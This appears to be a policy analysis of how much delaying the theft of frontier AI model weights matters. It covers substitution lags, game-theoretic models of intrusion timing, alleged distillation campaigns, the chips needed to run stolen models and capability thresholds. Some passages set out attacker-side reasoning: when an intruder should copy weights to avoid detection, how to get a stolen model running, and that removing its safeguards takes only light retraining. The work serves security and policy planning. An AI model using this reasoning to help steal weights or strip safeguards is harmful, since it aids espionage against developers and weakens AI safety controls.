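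In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science took a model that cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 66 per cent a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32 per cent a quarter.

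Other researchers have found much slower declines. Zhang and colleagues' price index, which holds capability and speed constant, fell by 71 per cent a year, or a little over threefold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used list prices for more than 3,000 models and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved in a year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. These estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Zhu left out tests whose questions might have leaked into training data, the annual rate changed by two-thirds of the main estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

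The findings differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu and Zhang and colleagues describe prices across the market. For a thief looking for a replacement, the better comparison is the cheapest model that the thief can run. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A thief who needs a data centre to run a stolen model may be able to get similar results from a home computer a year later.

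Stolen weights do not become cheaper to run nearly as fast as AI prices fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes nearly all of the fall in prices to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper hardware. Some newer designs, for example, use only a small part of the model for each token. A thief can adopt better software to run the stolen model, but cannot easily change its design once it has been trained.

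Building a substitute also takes less computing power as time passes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability falls 16-fold to almost 60-fold a year. If that is right, a follower who trains an equivalent model seven months after the leader needs a fifth to a tenth as much computing power. The range is wide and depends on estimates of how much computing power companies used, but the decline helps to explain how followers with far fewer chips can stay only months behind.

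### The head start from a single theft

Suppose that a state steals one model and never returns. The theft helps it only until it would have had a substitute anyway, so its head start is:

head start = substitution lag − the model's age when stolen

Both quantities are measured from the end of the model's training, and the head start cannot be negative. Four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's estimate for hacking, are reasonable values for the substitution lag.

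| Model's age when stolen | Head start with a four-month lag | Head start with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month |

If the lag is four months, a three-month delay removes three-quarters of the thief's head start, and one more month of delay would make the theft pointless. If the lag is seven months, the same delay removes less than half of the head start, and further delay is still worth having. Additional security therefore stops providing this kind of benefit sooner when the lag is shorter.

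The true lag may be longer than the public one, because developers keep finished models private for a time. If the public lag is four months but the true lag is six, stealing a model three months after training gives the thief a lead of three months instead of one.

For aims that depend on being ahead, a stolen model is also worth most at the beginning, when the thief's alternatives are weakest. If those alternatives improve steadily until they match the stolen model, the total advantage is proportional to the square of the head start. A three-month delay would then cut a four-month head start to one month, leaving the thief with one-sixteenth of the original advantage. The same delay would cut a seven-month head start to four months, leaving about a third. These figures are only a rough guide, because in reality the alternatives improve in jumps, when somebody releases a new model.

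For a task with a clear end, it matters more whether the thief has enough time to finish. If breaking into a network and copying its files takes six weeks, a three-month delay would prevent it when the lag is four months, because the thief's head start would shrink to one month. If the lag were seven months, the thief would still have four months, which is ample. If the task took only a week, the delay would not prevent it in either case.

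A software owner can fix a flaw before a substitute for the stolen model arrives, which ends the thief's chance to exploit it. Suppose a substitute arrives seven months after the model's training ends, but the owner fixes the flaw after five. A thief who takes the model as soon as training ends has five months to exploit the flaw, and a three-month delay reduces that to two.

When followers lag by four to seven months, stealing a single model saves the thief only months. This casts doubt on some of the stronger warnings about theft, such as the claim in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The claim would be more accurate if followers fell years behind, perhaps for lack of chips.

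Even if a stolen model greatly speeds up the thief's own research, it may put the thief ahead by less than the length of its head start. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. In a four-month head start, a thief could use it to do 20 months' worth of research at its old pace, a gain of 16 months. But without the theft, the thief would have had an equally good model after four months, and could then have done those 16 months' worth of research in a little over three. The theft therefore puts the thief only a little over three months ahead.

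## What if the thief returns for every new model?

A thief who copies one model and leaves gets a head start of a few months at most, because substitutes soon catch up with the stolen copy. An intruder with standing access to the developer's systems takes each new model as it appears, so its head start lasts as long as the access does. Delaying such a thief determines how far behind the leading developer it stays, but doesn't end its advantage.

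### Delay and the interval between models

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every *c* months, and the thief obtains each one *d* months after its completion. In every cycle, the thief lacks the newest model for the first *d* months and has it for the rest, so it has the best model for this share of the time:

share = 1 − d/c

If *d* is at least as long as *c*, the share is zero, because the next model is ready by the time the thief gets the current one. The table applies the formula to a three-month delay. It assumes steady progress, so a model that comes 12 months after its predecessor contains 12 months of progress.

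| Months between models | Share of time with the best model | Gap while the thief is behind | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 3 months of progress | 3 months |
| 6 | 50% | 6 months of progress | 3 months |
| 12 | 75% | 12 months of progress | 3 months |
| 18 | 83% | 18 months of progress | 3 months |

The thief is three months behind on average, however often new models come out. If each theft is delayed by *d* months and new models come out every *c* months, the thief is behind for *d/c* of the time, by *c* months of progress, so the average gap is *d/c* × *c* = *d*. The interval affects only how that gap is spread over time. With yearly models, the thief is a whole generation behind for three months and level for nine, while with quarterly models it is always slightly behind.

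Frequent releases therefore protect a developer less than the second column suggests. The leading companies now release a top model every two to three months or faster, so a thief delayed by three months would never have the newest one. But a developer that replaced one large yearly model with four small ones would cut the share of time the thief has the best model from 75 per cent to zero without changing the average gap.

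Real progress is uneven, but this does not change the average gap, because every improvement reaches the thief *d* months late. Over a long period, the average gap equals *d* months of progress at the average pace. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on its capabilities index rose by 14 points per year. At that pace, a three-month delay keeps the thief 3.5 points behind on average. At the faster pace between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, it keeps the thief nearly five points behind.

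### What the thief would have had anyway

A follower that steals nothing still gets a substitute for each model after the substitution lag, *L*, so its average gap is *L* months of progress. With standing access, the average gap is *d* or *L*, whichever is smaller. Theft therefore gains the follower *L − d* months of progress for as long as the access lasts, or nothing if *d* exceeds *L*.

If the thief would otherwise lag the frontier by seven months and needs one month to steal each new model, theft puts it six months ahead of where it would have been. Delaying each theft by another three months halves that benefit. If the lag is only four months, the same delay eliminates the benefit, and delaying theft any longer achieves nothing more.

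The shares in the table include time when the thief would have had an equally good model without stealing. If the leader releases a new model every year and a follower lags by four months, the follower matches the leader 67 per cent of the time without theft. Stealing each model after a three-month delay raises this only to 75 per cent. If the lag is seven months, the same theft raises the share from 42 to 75 per cent.

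The lag can also change without warning. When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as matching Anthropic's Mythos months earlier than expected. But K3 was much weaker than Mythos at hacking, so the lag in hacking ability had shrunk less than the headlines implied.

### Delaying the break-in or delaying each copy

A developer can delay theft by making its systems harder to break into, or by slowing down each theft by an intruder who is already inside. The values of these two kinds of delay differ greatly when the thief stays inside.

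Suppose the substitution lag is seven months and, with no delay, a thief could get every new model immediately for two years. If better security delays the break-in by three months but does nothing afterwards, the thief loses its advantage for three of the 24 months, or about 13 per cent. If the thief is inside from the start but needs three months to obtain each model, its advantage falls from seven months of progress to four for the whole period, a loss of 43 per cent. A delay to the break-in alone would have to last more than ten months to cause the same loss.

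The difference grows the longer the intruder stays. A developer that regularly finds and removes intruders gets some of the same benefit, because the thief has to break in again to steal later models.

### Taking today's model or waiting for a better one

Copying a very large file may expose an intruder who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The thief may therefore have to either take the current model or wait for a better one and risk the developer discovering the intrusion first.

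Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analysed a more general version of this choice. In their model, an attacker has a secret way into a rival's computers and knows what it could gain by using it today, but not what it could gain later. These possible gains are the stakes. The attacker sets a threshold, *T*, and acts only when the stakes, *s*, reach it. Two probabilities describe the secret way in. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it still works if the attacker leaves it alone. The value of the way in, *V*, is:

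V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor, *w*, makes later gains count for less. Axelrod and Iliev set *w* at 0.9 for one-year periods.

They illustrate the formula with stakes set by the roll of a die. If using the way in halves its chance of survival, an attacker with a persistence of 0.1 should act on any roll, because the way in will probably vanish anyway. With a persistence of 1, the attacker should wait for a four or higher. Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence fixed at 0.8, an attacker with a stealth of 0.1 should wait for a three or higher, but one with a stealth of 0.8 should act on any roll. Rare, very large gains also make it better to wait. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, an attacker should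 wait for a three or higher on an ordinary die, but for an 8 or higher if the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Axelrod and Iliev apply this reasoning to real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on four flaws unknown to the software makers. Any of them might have been discovered, so the attackers had reason to hurry. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early when it stopped exporting rare earths in 2010 to pressure Japan over a detained ship's captain. China's near-monopoly could have lasted for years, but using it led Japan, the United States and others to invest in other sources.

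Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that an intruder who can copy weights unnoticed should steal every new AI model, while one who expects a theft to end its access should wait for an important one. It also implies that faster discovery of software flaws makes thieves less patient. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws within three years, which gave a secret flaw a persistence close to 1. That figure is probably out of date. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with an Anthropic model than in all of 2025.

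The model fits AI theft poorly in two ways. It treats the stakes as random, but a thief knows that a better AI model will probably be ready within months. It also counts the gain from each theft separately, although a thief who already has one AI model gains only the next one's improvement over it.

A simpler calculation allows for the next model's arrival. Suppose copying is certain to expose the intruder, so the thief can take only one model. If the current model is *a* months old, taking it now gives a head start of *L − a* months. Waiting *m* months for the next model gives the full *L* months, but only if the access survives. If the chance of survival is *p* each month, the thief should wait when:

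p^m × L > L − a

Suppose the model is two months old, the next is due in a month and the lag is seven months. The thief can steal the current model now and gain five months for certain, or wait for the next one and possibly gain seven. Waiting is better on average if the monthly chance of survival is above 71 per cent. With a four-month lag, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, because the current model has already lost half its head start.

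A patient thief will therefore try to strike just after a model is finished. Searching for hidden intruders helps even when it does not find them, because it can push the thief to settle for an older model. In the seven-month example, a thief with a 90 per cent chance of staying undetected for the month would wait for the new model, with an expected head start of 6.3 months. At 60 per cent, it would take the two-month-old model and get a head start of five months.

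### A contest over access

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the defender does not respond to the attacker. Real developers change passwords, rebuild machines and shut intruders out, and the intruders then try to return. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game between two players over one resource, such as a password or a computer network.

Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a fixed cost. For example, a defender might reinstall a server's software, and an attacker might break in again. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player finds out who had control only by moving. Each player's benefit is the share of time it is in control minus the average cost of its moves.

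In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. The defender moves α₀ times a month and the attacker α₁ times, and an attacker's move costs as much as *k₁* months of control are worth. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker's benefit is:

α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁

The first term is the attacker's share of the time. On average, an attacker breaks in halfway between two of the defender's moves, and so keeps control for half an interval. If that much control is worth less than the cost of breaking in, k₁, the attacker does best to give up. This is the case when the defender moves more than 1/(2k₁) times a month. For example, if a break-in costs as much as two months of control are worth, the attacker does best to give up when the defender cleans the system more often than every four months.

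An attacker who can find out when the defender last moved is harder to deter. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, put the rate at which the defender must move to deter this attacker at 1/k₁, or more than once every two months in the same example. They also advise against a fixed timetable, because an attacker who learns it can break in just after each cleaning and stay in control almost all the time.

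Often neither player gives up. Suppose each move costs the defender as much as a month of control is worth, and costs the attacker one and a half times that. If the defender moves every three months and the attacker every four and a half, neither can do better by changing its pace. The attacker has control a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth. In this version of the game, the player with the higher cost per move always has a net benefit of zero.

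FlipIt describes access to a network well, because a developer can make a stolen password useless by changing it. It does not describe possession of a stolen model well, because a developer that regains control of its network cannot take back weights that have already left it. The thief also does not need control for long. In the last example, a thief that could copy a model as soon as it got in would wait an average of about 1.1 months to steal a model finished at a random moment, even though the developer keeps it out two-thirds of the time. Keeping intruders out most of the time therefore does not delay theft for long unless copying is also slow.

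The payoffs would also change how the players behave. A thief who wants models needs only one successful break-in per model, and will stop trying when one success costs more than a head start of *L − d* months is worth. Substitutes that arrive sooner could therefore discourage the thief even if the developer's security stayed the same.

### Distillation as another way to keep up

Distillation lets a follower keep up with each new model without breaking in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

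*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, compiles Anthropic's later figures. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. The total for four Chinese companies is at least 44.8 million. SCSP notes that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

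OpenAI was slower to accuse anyone over Kimi K3. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September the company accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

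Distillation usually starts later than theft could, because the follower has to wait until outsiders can use the model. It must then collect the model's answers and train on them. If the leader keeps a model private for three months and the follower's training takes another three, the follower is at least six months behind. The follower can be much quicker if it just adds a last stage of training to an existing model. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it presented about five weeks after Fable 5's release.

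Training on a model's answers also usually captures less of its ability than copying its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers, which kept much of its mathematical ability but less of its scientific ability. R1 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test and 72 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. The largest of the smaller models scored 94 and 62 per cent, and the smallest scored 84 and 34 per cent.

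### How much distillation explains

The three American agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic says more cautiously that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Both have reasons to stress the problem. Anthropic, for example, campaigns for tighter controls on chips and model access. Neither measures how much more slowly the companies would have advanced without distillation.

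Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. Their advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The error may be only in the stated period, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact timing.

The history of the gap doesn't settle the question either. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index show China trailing by 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine by that November. The agencies' account starts in late 2024, so much of the narrowing probably came before the campaigns they describe, and the gap widened while those campaigns were under way. It might have widened more without them. SCSP warns that test scores can't show how much of China's gains came from distillation and how much from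 its own engineering.

Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, thinks the concerns are largely overblown. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, he said that distillation is only a small part of training. American companies do it too. Thinking Machines, for example, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan described distillation as one of several ways Chinese companies cope with a shortage of computing power.

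A White House memorandum of April 2026 played down the results of distillation, though not its extent, saying that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. AISI's mixed hacking results for the model's successor, GLM-5.2, partly support him.

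The most useful estimate is from Epoch AI, though it calls its evidence patchy. It thinks distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar ability several times over, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also needs little data, since about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But to reason well across many kinds of tasks, a model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error, which the follower has to do itself.

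If the computing power needed for a given ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, a fivefold saving is roughly equivalent to waiting five to seven months. Without distillation, a lag of four to seven months might therefore grow to between nine and 14 months. Anthropic's policy paper claims that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but does not separate the two effects.

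If developers stopped distillation, stolen weights would become more valuable, and delaying a theft beyond seven months would start to be worthwhile. Stopping distillation may be hard, though. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may be able to stop direct extraction, but that followers can also buy other people's conversations with the models.

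### Stealing the methods as well

An intruder who stays for months may also learn how the developer trains its models. Much of this knowledge is about which ideas worked and which failed. Learning this independently is expensive, because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from others' results, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

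Methods already spread without theft, as researchers change jobs, talk to each other and reconstruct ideas from public hints. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced reasoning models of their own within months. Stealing the details of a method could save a follower much of that time.

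But methods do not replace computing power. A follower that learned a new method on the day of a release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some methods also bring larger gains to companies that can train larger models.

The main advantage of stolen methods is that they can keep improving the thief's own models after the developer has shut the thief out and substitutes have caught up with the last stolen model. Slowing the transfer of large files would do little to protect methods, because they take up little space.

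Delaying the theft of weights is also less useful if the thief has stolen methods. If the methods shorten the substitution lag from seven months to five, stealing each model three months after its completion gains the thief two months of progress instead of four. Delaying the theft of each model's weights by another two months would eliminate that gain, but the thief would still be two months closer to the frontier than without the methods.

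## What does a thief need before stolen weights are useful?

To use a stolen model, a thief needs chips to run it, compatible software and engineers who can make the two work together. A state could probably have one copy of a very large model running within days or weeks. Running thousands of copies takes far more chips, and most estimates put China's AI computing power at between a tenth and a fifth of the United States'. That shortage severely limits some uses of a stolen model but barely affects others.

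### The hardware for one copy

American developers keep the size of their models secret, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, so its requirements are public. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, which are specialised chips for AI calculations.

That recommendation is for efficiency. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that the model runs better on large groups of chips with fast connections. The minimum is much lower, and depends mainly on how many chips it takes to hold the whole file in memory. On the day of release, the chipmaker AMD ran Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X chips. A day later, Hyperstack ran it on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for $64 an hour. At that price, one copy costs about $560,000 a year and a group of 64 chips about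 $1.1 million, which almost any state could afford.

### From possession to use

Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 was ready for use eleven minutes after the company started the software. But Moonshot had published the model's design, and other people had already written the software to run it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced on the day the weights came out that vLLM, a widely used free program, could run the model.

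Even then, it did not always work. One user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, tried Kimi K3 on Nvidia's H200 chips. Doubling the chips from 16 to 32 should have roughly halved the memory that the weights used on each one, but it fell only from 130 to 127 gigabytes, apparently because the software was putting a full copy of one large component on every chip. With 16 chips, the weights left room for about 22,000 tokens of text at a time, although the model can handle a million.

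A thief with an unreleased American model would have no public software to start from. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that working out how to run such a model from the weights alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual its design was. Even Gemma, an open-weight Google model, took a fair amount of work to run properly, although Google had published a description and some faulty code. But the commenters thought that a thief who could take the weights could very likely take part of the code too, which would make the design fairly easy to work out.

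Stolen code may not suit the thief's chips. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, so a thief with Nvidia or Huawei chips might have to rewrite part of the code. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". China's AI companies have engineers who deal with such problems, but a spy agency that asked them for help would let more people know about the theft.

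Time spent setting up the model shortens the thief's head start. For a thief four months behind the developer, a model stolen two months after training gives a two-month head start if it can be used at once, but only one month if setting it up takes a month. An intruder who gets the code early can do much of this work before getting the weights. Set-up time therefore protects the developer less against an intruder who has been inside for months than against a thief who takes everything at once.

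### What the thief could do with it

The table gives rough estimates for a state that has already got the model running, except that selling the weights doesn't require running them.

| Use | Computing power needed | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the weights | Almost none | On payment |
| Getting advice that the safeguards would block | One copy, plus a little further training | Within days or weeks |
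| Hacking and intelligence analysis | One copy to thousands | Within weeks |
| Mass surveillance | Thousands of copies | Over months |
| Training the thief's own models on its answers | Hundreds of chips for the answers, many more for training | After months |
| Speeding up AI research | As much as the thief has | After months |
| Selling access to the public | Thousands of copies | Probably never |

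Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability for targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking, which needs little equipment beyond the model and a network connection. It is more doubtful for weapons, because an army has to connect the model to other equipment and test the result.

Removing a model's safeguards takes some further training, but far less than it took to make the model. A Chinese agency may gain little from the lack of safeguards alone, because it could already use a fairly compliant model. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The agency would gain mainly from the stolen model's greater ability.

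A thief who wants to train its own models can collect answers from the stolen one without fraudulent accounts or usage limits. vLLM ran Kimi K3 on 16 Nvidia chips at up to 370 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, ten such groups of chips would produce four billion tokens, enough to distil R1, in less than two weeks, or sooner if each group handled several requests at once. Training on those tokens takes much longer.

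The weights may also contain some of the developer's methods. Banerjee suggests that if a developer had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could extract trade secrets by questioning it. A commenter on the post doubted that current models contain details of how their developers trained them. Even if they do, the thief would need to check the answers by experiment, because models can give false ones.

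Banerjee thinks another country might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but that only the very few countries competing at the frontier would buy them. A thief who sold access to the public would also risk the developer recognising its own model. The developer could, for instance, train the model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into any suspicious service. If it discovered the theft, it would probably tighten its security, and the thief could lose access to later models.

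### When open models are close behind

Banerjee argues that buyers have little use for stolen weights when open-weight models are close behind. This is convincing for general-purpose use of a released model, but less so for hacking, where open models lag by four to seven months.

The argument is weakest for unreleased models. If the public lag is four months and the developer keeps its new model private for three, a thief who steals it as soon as training ends can be seven months ahead of the best open model. On METR's trend, seven months of progress is nearly a fourfold increase in time horizon, compared with a little over twofold for four months.

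Banerjee's exception for unreleased models seems too narrow, because it mainly covers those that speed up AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. A hacking service would have wanted it even if it had been useless for AI research.

The exception may also overstate how much a stolen model speeds up research. In Banerjee's fivefold example, the stolen model makes it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to overtake the leader. But research also needs chips for experiments. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's forecast of US-China competition, multiplying the number of excellent researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times as fast, because computing power does not grow with them. A thief short of chips would have to divide them between running the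 stolen model and testing its ideas.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of the American advantage over China in advanced AI chips vary from about 5:1 to about 14:1. AI Futures Project gave the United States 75 per cent of the world's chips in 2024 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5:1. The figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* work out at about 7:1, and Dan Wang gives much the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about 9:1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner instead of location, gives the highest ratio, about 14:1.

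| Source | US advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced chips in 2024 |
| Epoch AI, by location | 7 to 1 | Computing power installed since 2022 |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | Computing capacity in late 2026 |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | AI computing power in late 2026 |
| Anthropic | 11 to 1 | A forecast that assumes tighter US controls |
| Epoch AI, by owner | about 14 to 1 | Five large US companies and all Chinese companies, end of 2025 |

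Several of these sources have a stake in the number. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for chip controls. AI Futures Project also wants the government to enforce those controls more strictly. Parrack argues that the United States can afford to slow down AI research, and a large advantage supports that argument. Wang wants Americans to embrace AI. Epoch AI neither makes chips nor develops frontier models, so its estimates are probably the safest to use.

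Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That forecast makes it hard to believe a Huawei executive's claim in 2025, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the chips.

The 14-to-one ratio leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate also excludes rented computing power.

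National totals also exaggerate the gap in computing power between a state and a single developer, because American chips belong to many companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. AI Futures Project imagined China pooling 10 per cent of the world's computing power in one project while the leading American developer had 15 to 20 per cent, which would give the thief at least half as much as its victim.

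China has enough computing power to run many copies of a stolen model. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of the country's largest for AI. It has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its computing power equals that of 81,000 H100s. At 32 H100s per copy, that is enough to run about 2,500 copies of Kimi K3, although Huawei's chips may need a different arrangement.

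### The rule on renting chips abroad

For years, American export controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment limits.

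The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

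"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chips' computing power, at one data centre or a linked group. Compute Law Blog mentions a limit of 21,000 units per chip in a separate rule on exports to China. A customer could use about 570 chips just under that limit before the data centre's supplier needed a licence. That is too few to train a frontier model but enough to run at least 17 copies of one the size of Kimi K3.

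The rule will therefore do more to stop Chinese companies from building a substitute than to stop a spy agency from running a few stolen copies. The agency would probably avoid foreign data centres anyway, since their owners might notice what it was running.

### The same model with a tenth of the chips

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 copies of its model, and a thief with a tenth of the computing power can run 1,000. Suppose also that each copy can search one program a day for flaws or monitor the messages of 1,000 people.

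| Use | Developer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Advising one team of weapons designers | 1 copy | 1 copy |
| Searching 500 programs for flaws | 1 day | 1 day |
| Searching 50,000 programs for flaws | 5 days | 50 days |
| Monitoring messages | 10 million people | 1 million people |
| AI research, relative speed | 100% | about 30% |

The research figure comes from Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This implies speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a tenfold difference in chips produces about a threefold difference in speed. The estimate is for a smaller difference between two companies with equally capable models, and the relationship may not hold for a tenfold difference.

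A thief with fewer chips can do proportionally less surveillance, or any other work that needs a copy of the model for each person or task. Public sales might shrink even more, because a small provider has higher costs per customer. Having fewer chips hardly limits advice or attacks on a few chosen targets. Parrack argues that the American advantage would allow several AI defenders for every AI attacker, but this helps only if the defenders work on the programs that the attacker has chosen.

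### What another month of delay is worth

If a thief has a tenth of the developer's computing power and wants the model for surveillance, a month's delay denies it only a tenth of what it would deny a thief with as much computing power as the developer. The thief could also use its chips to run its own, weaker model during the delay. If the thief wants the model for a small hacking operation, a month's delay is worth as much as it would be against a thief with ten times the chips, but a delay helps only if it leaves the thief with less than a few days of head start.

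Delay can be more valuable when the thief is short of chips and has a large task to finish. Suppose the substitution lag is four months and the thief wants to search all 50,000 programs, which takes 50 days. A two-month delay leaves it 60 days, which is enough time to finish. A three-month delay leaves 30 days, enough for only 30,000 programs. A thief with the developer's computing power needs five days, so it would finish in either case. The thief with few chips would probably search the most valuable programs first, though, so the 20,000 it missed would be less valuable on average than the 30,000 it searched.

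A shortage of chips also slows the thief's own development, which lengthens the substitution lag. It therefore often makes each month of delay less valuable, but increases the number of months for which delay is useful.

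## At what capabilities does the date of a theft begin to matter?

Delaying a theft by a month is worth little if the model is only a slightly better chatbot, but may be worth a great deal if it is the first model able to design a new biological weapon. A model with that ability has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a new kind of harm or advantage becomes possible. The date of a theft matters most between the day a developer finishes the first model to cross a threshold and the day the thief would have had a substitute anyway.

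### Why gradual progress produces thresholds

Models mostly improve gradually, but many harmful projects succeed only if every part succeeds. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and a model has the same chance of completing each one.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An ordinary-looking improvement in the success rate per step, from 80 to 95 per cent, makes a complete attack about 30 times as likely. The rise is usually less steep in practice, because real attackers can repeat a failed step or ask a human expert for help. A threshold is therefore more like a range of capability over which the chance of a complete attack rises quickly than a single point. Kimi K3, which completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, was probably in the middle of such a range.

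### Three models and one threshold

Suppose a developer finishes three models in 2027. Birch is the first of them that can break into the well-defended control systems of a power grid without human help. A thief would have a substitute for each model six months after its training ends.

| Model | Training ends | Can it attack the grid unaided? | Thief would have a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
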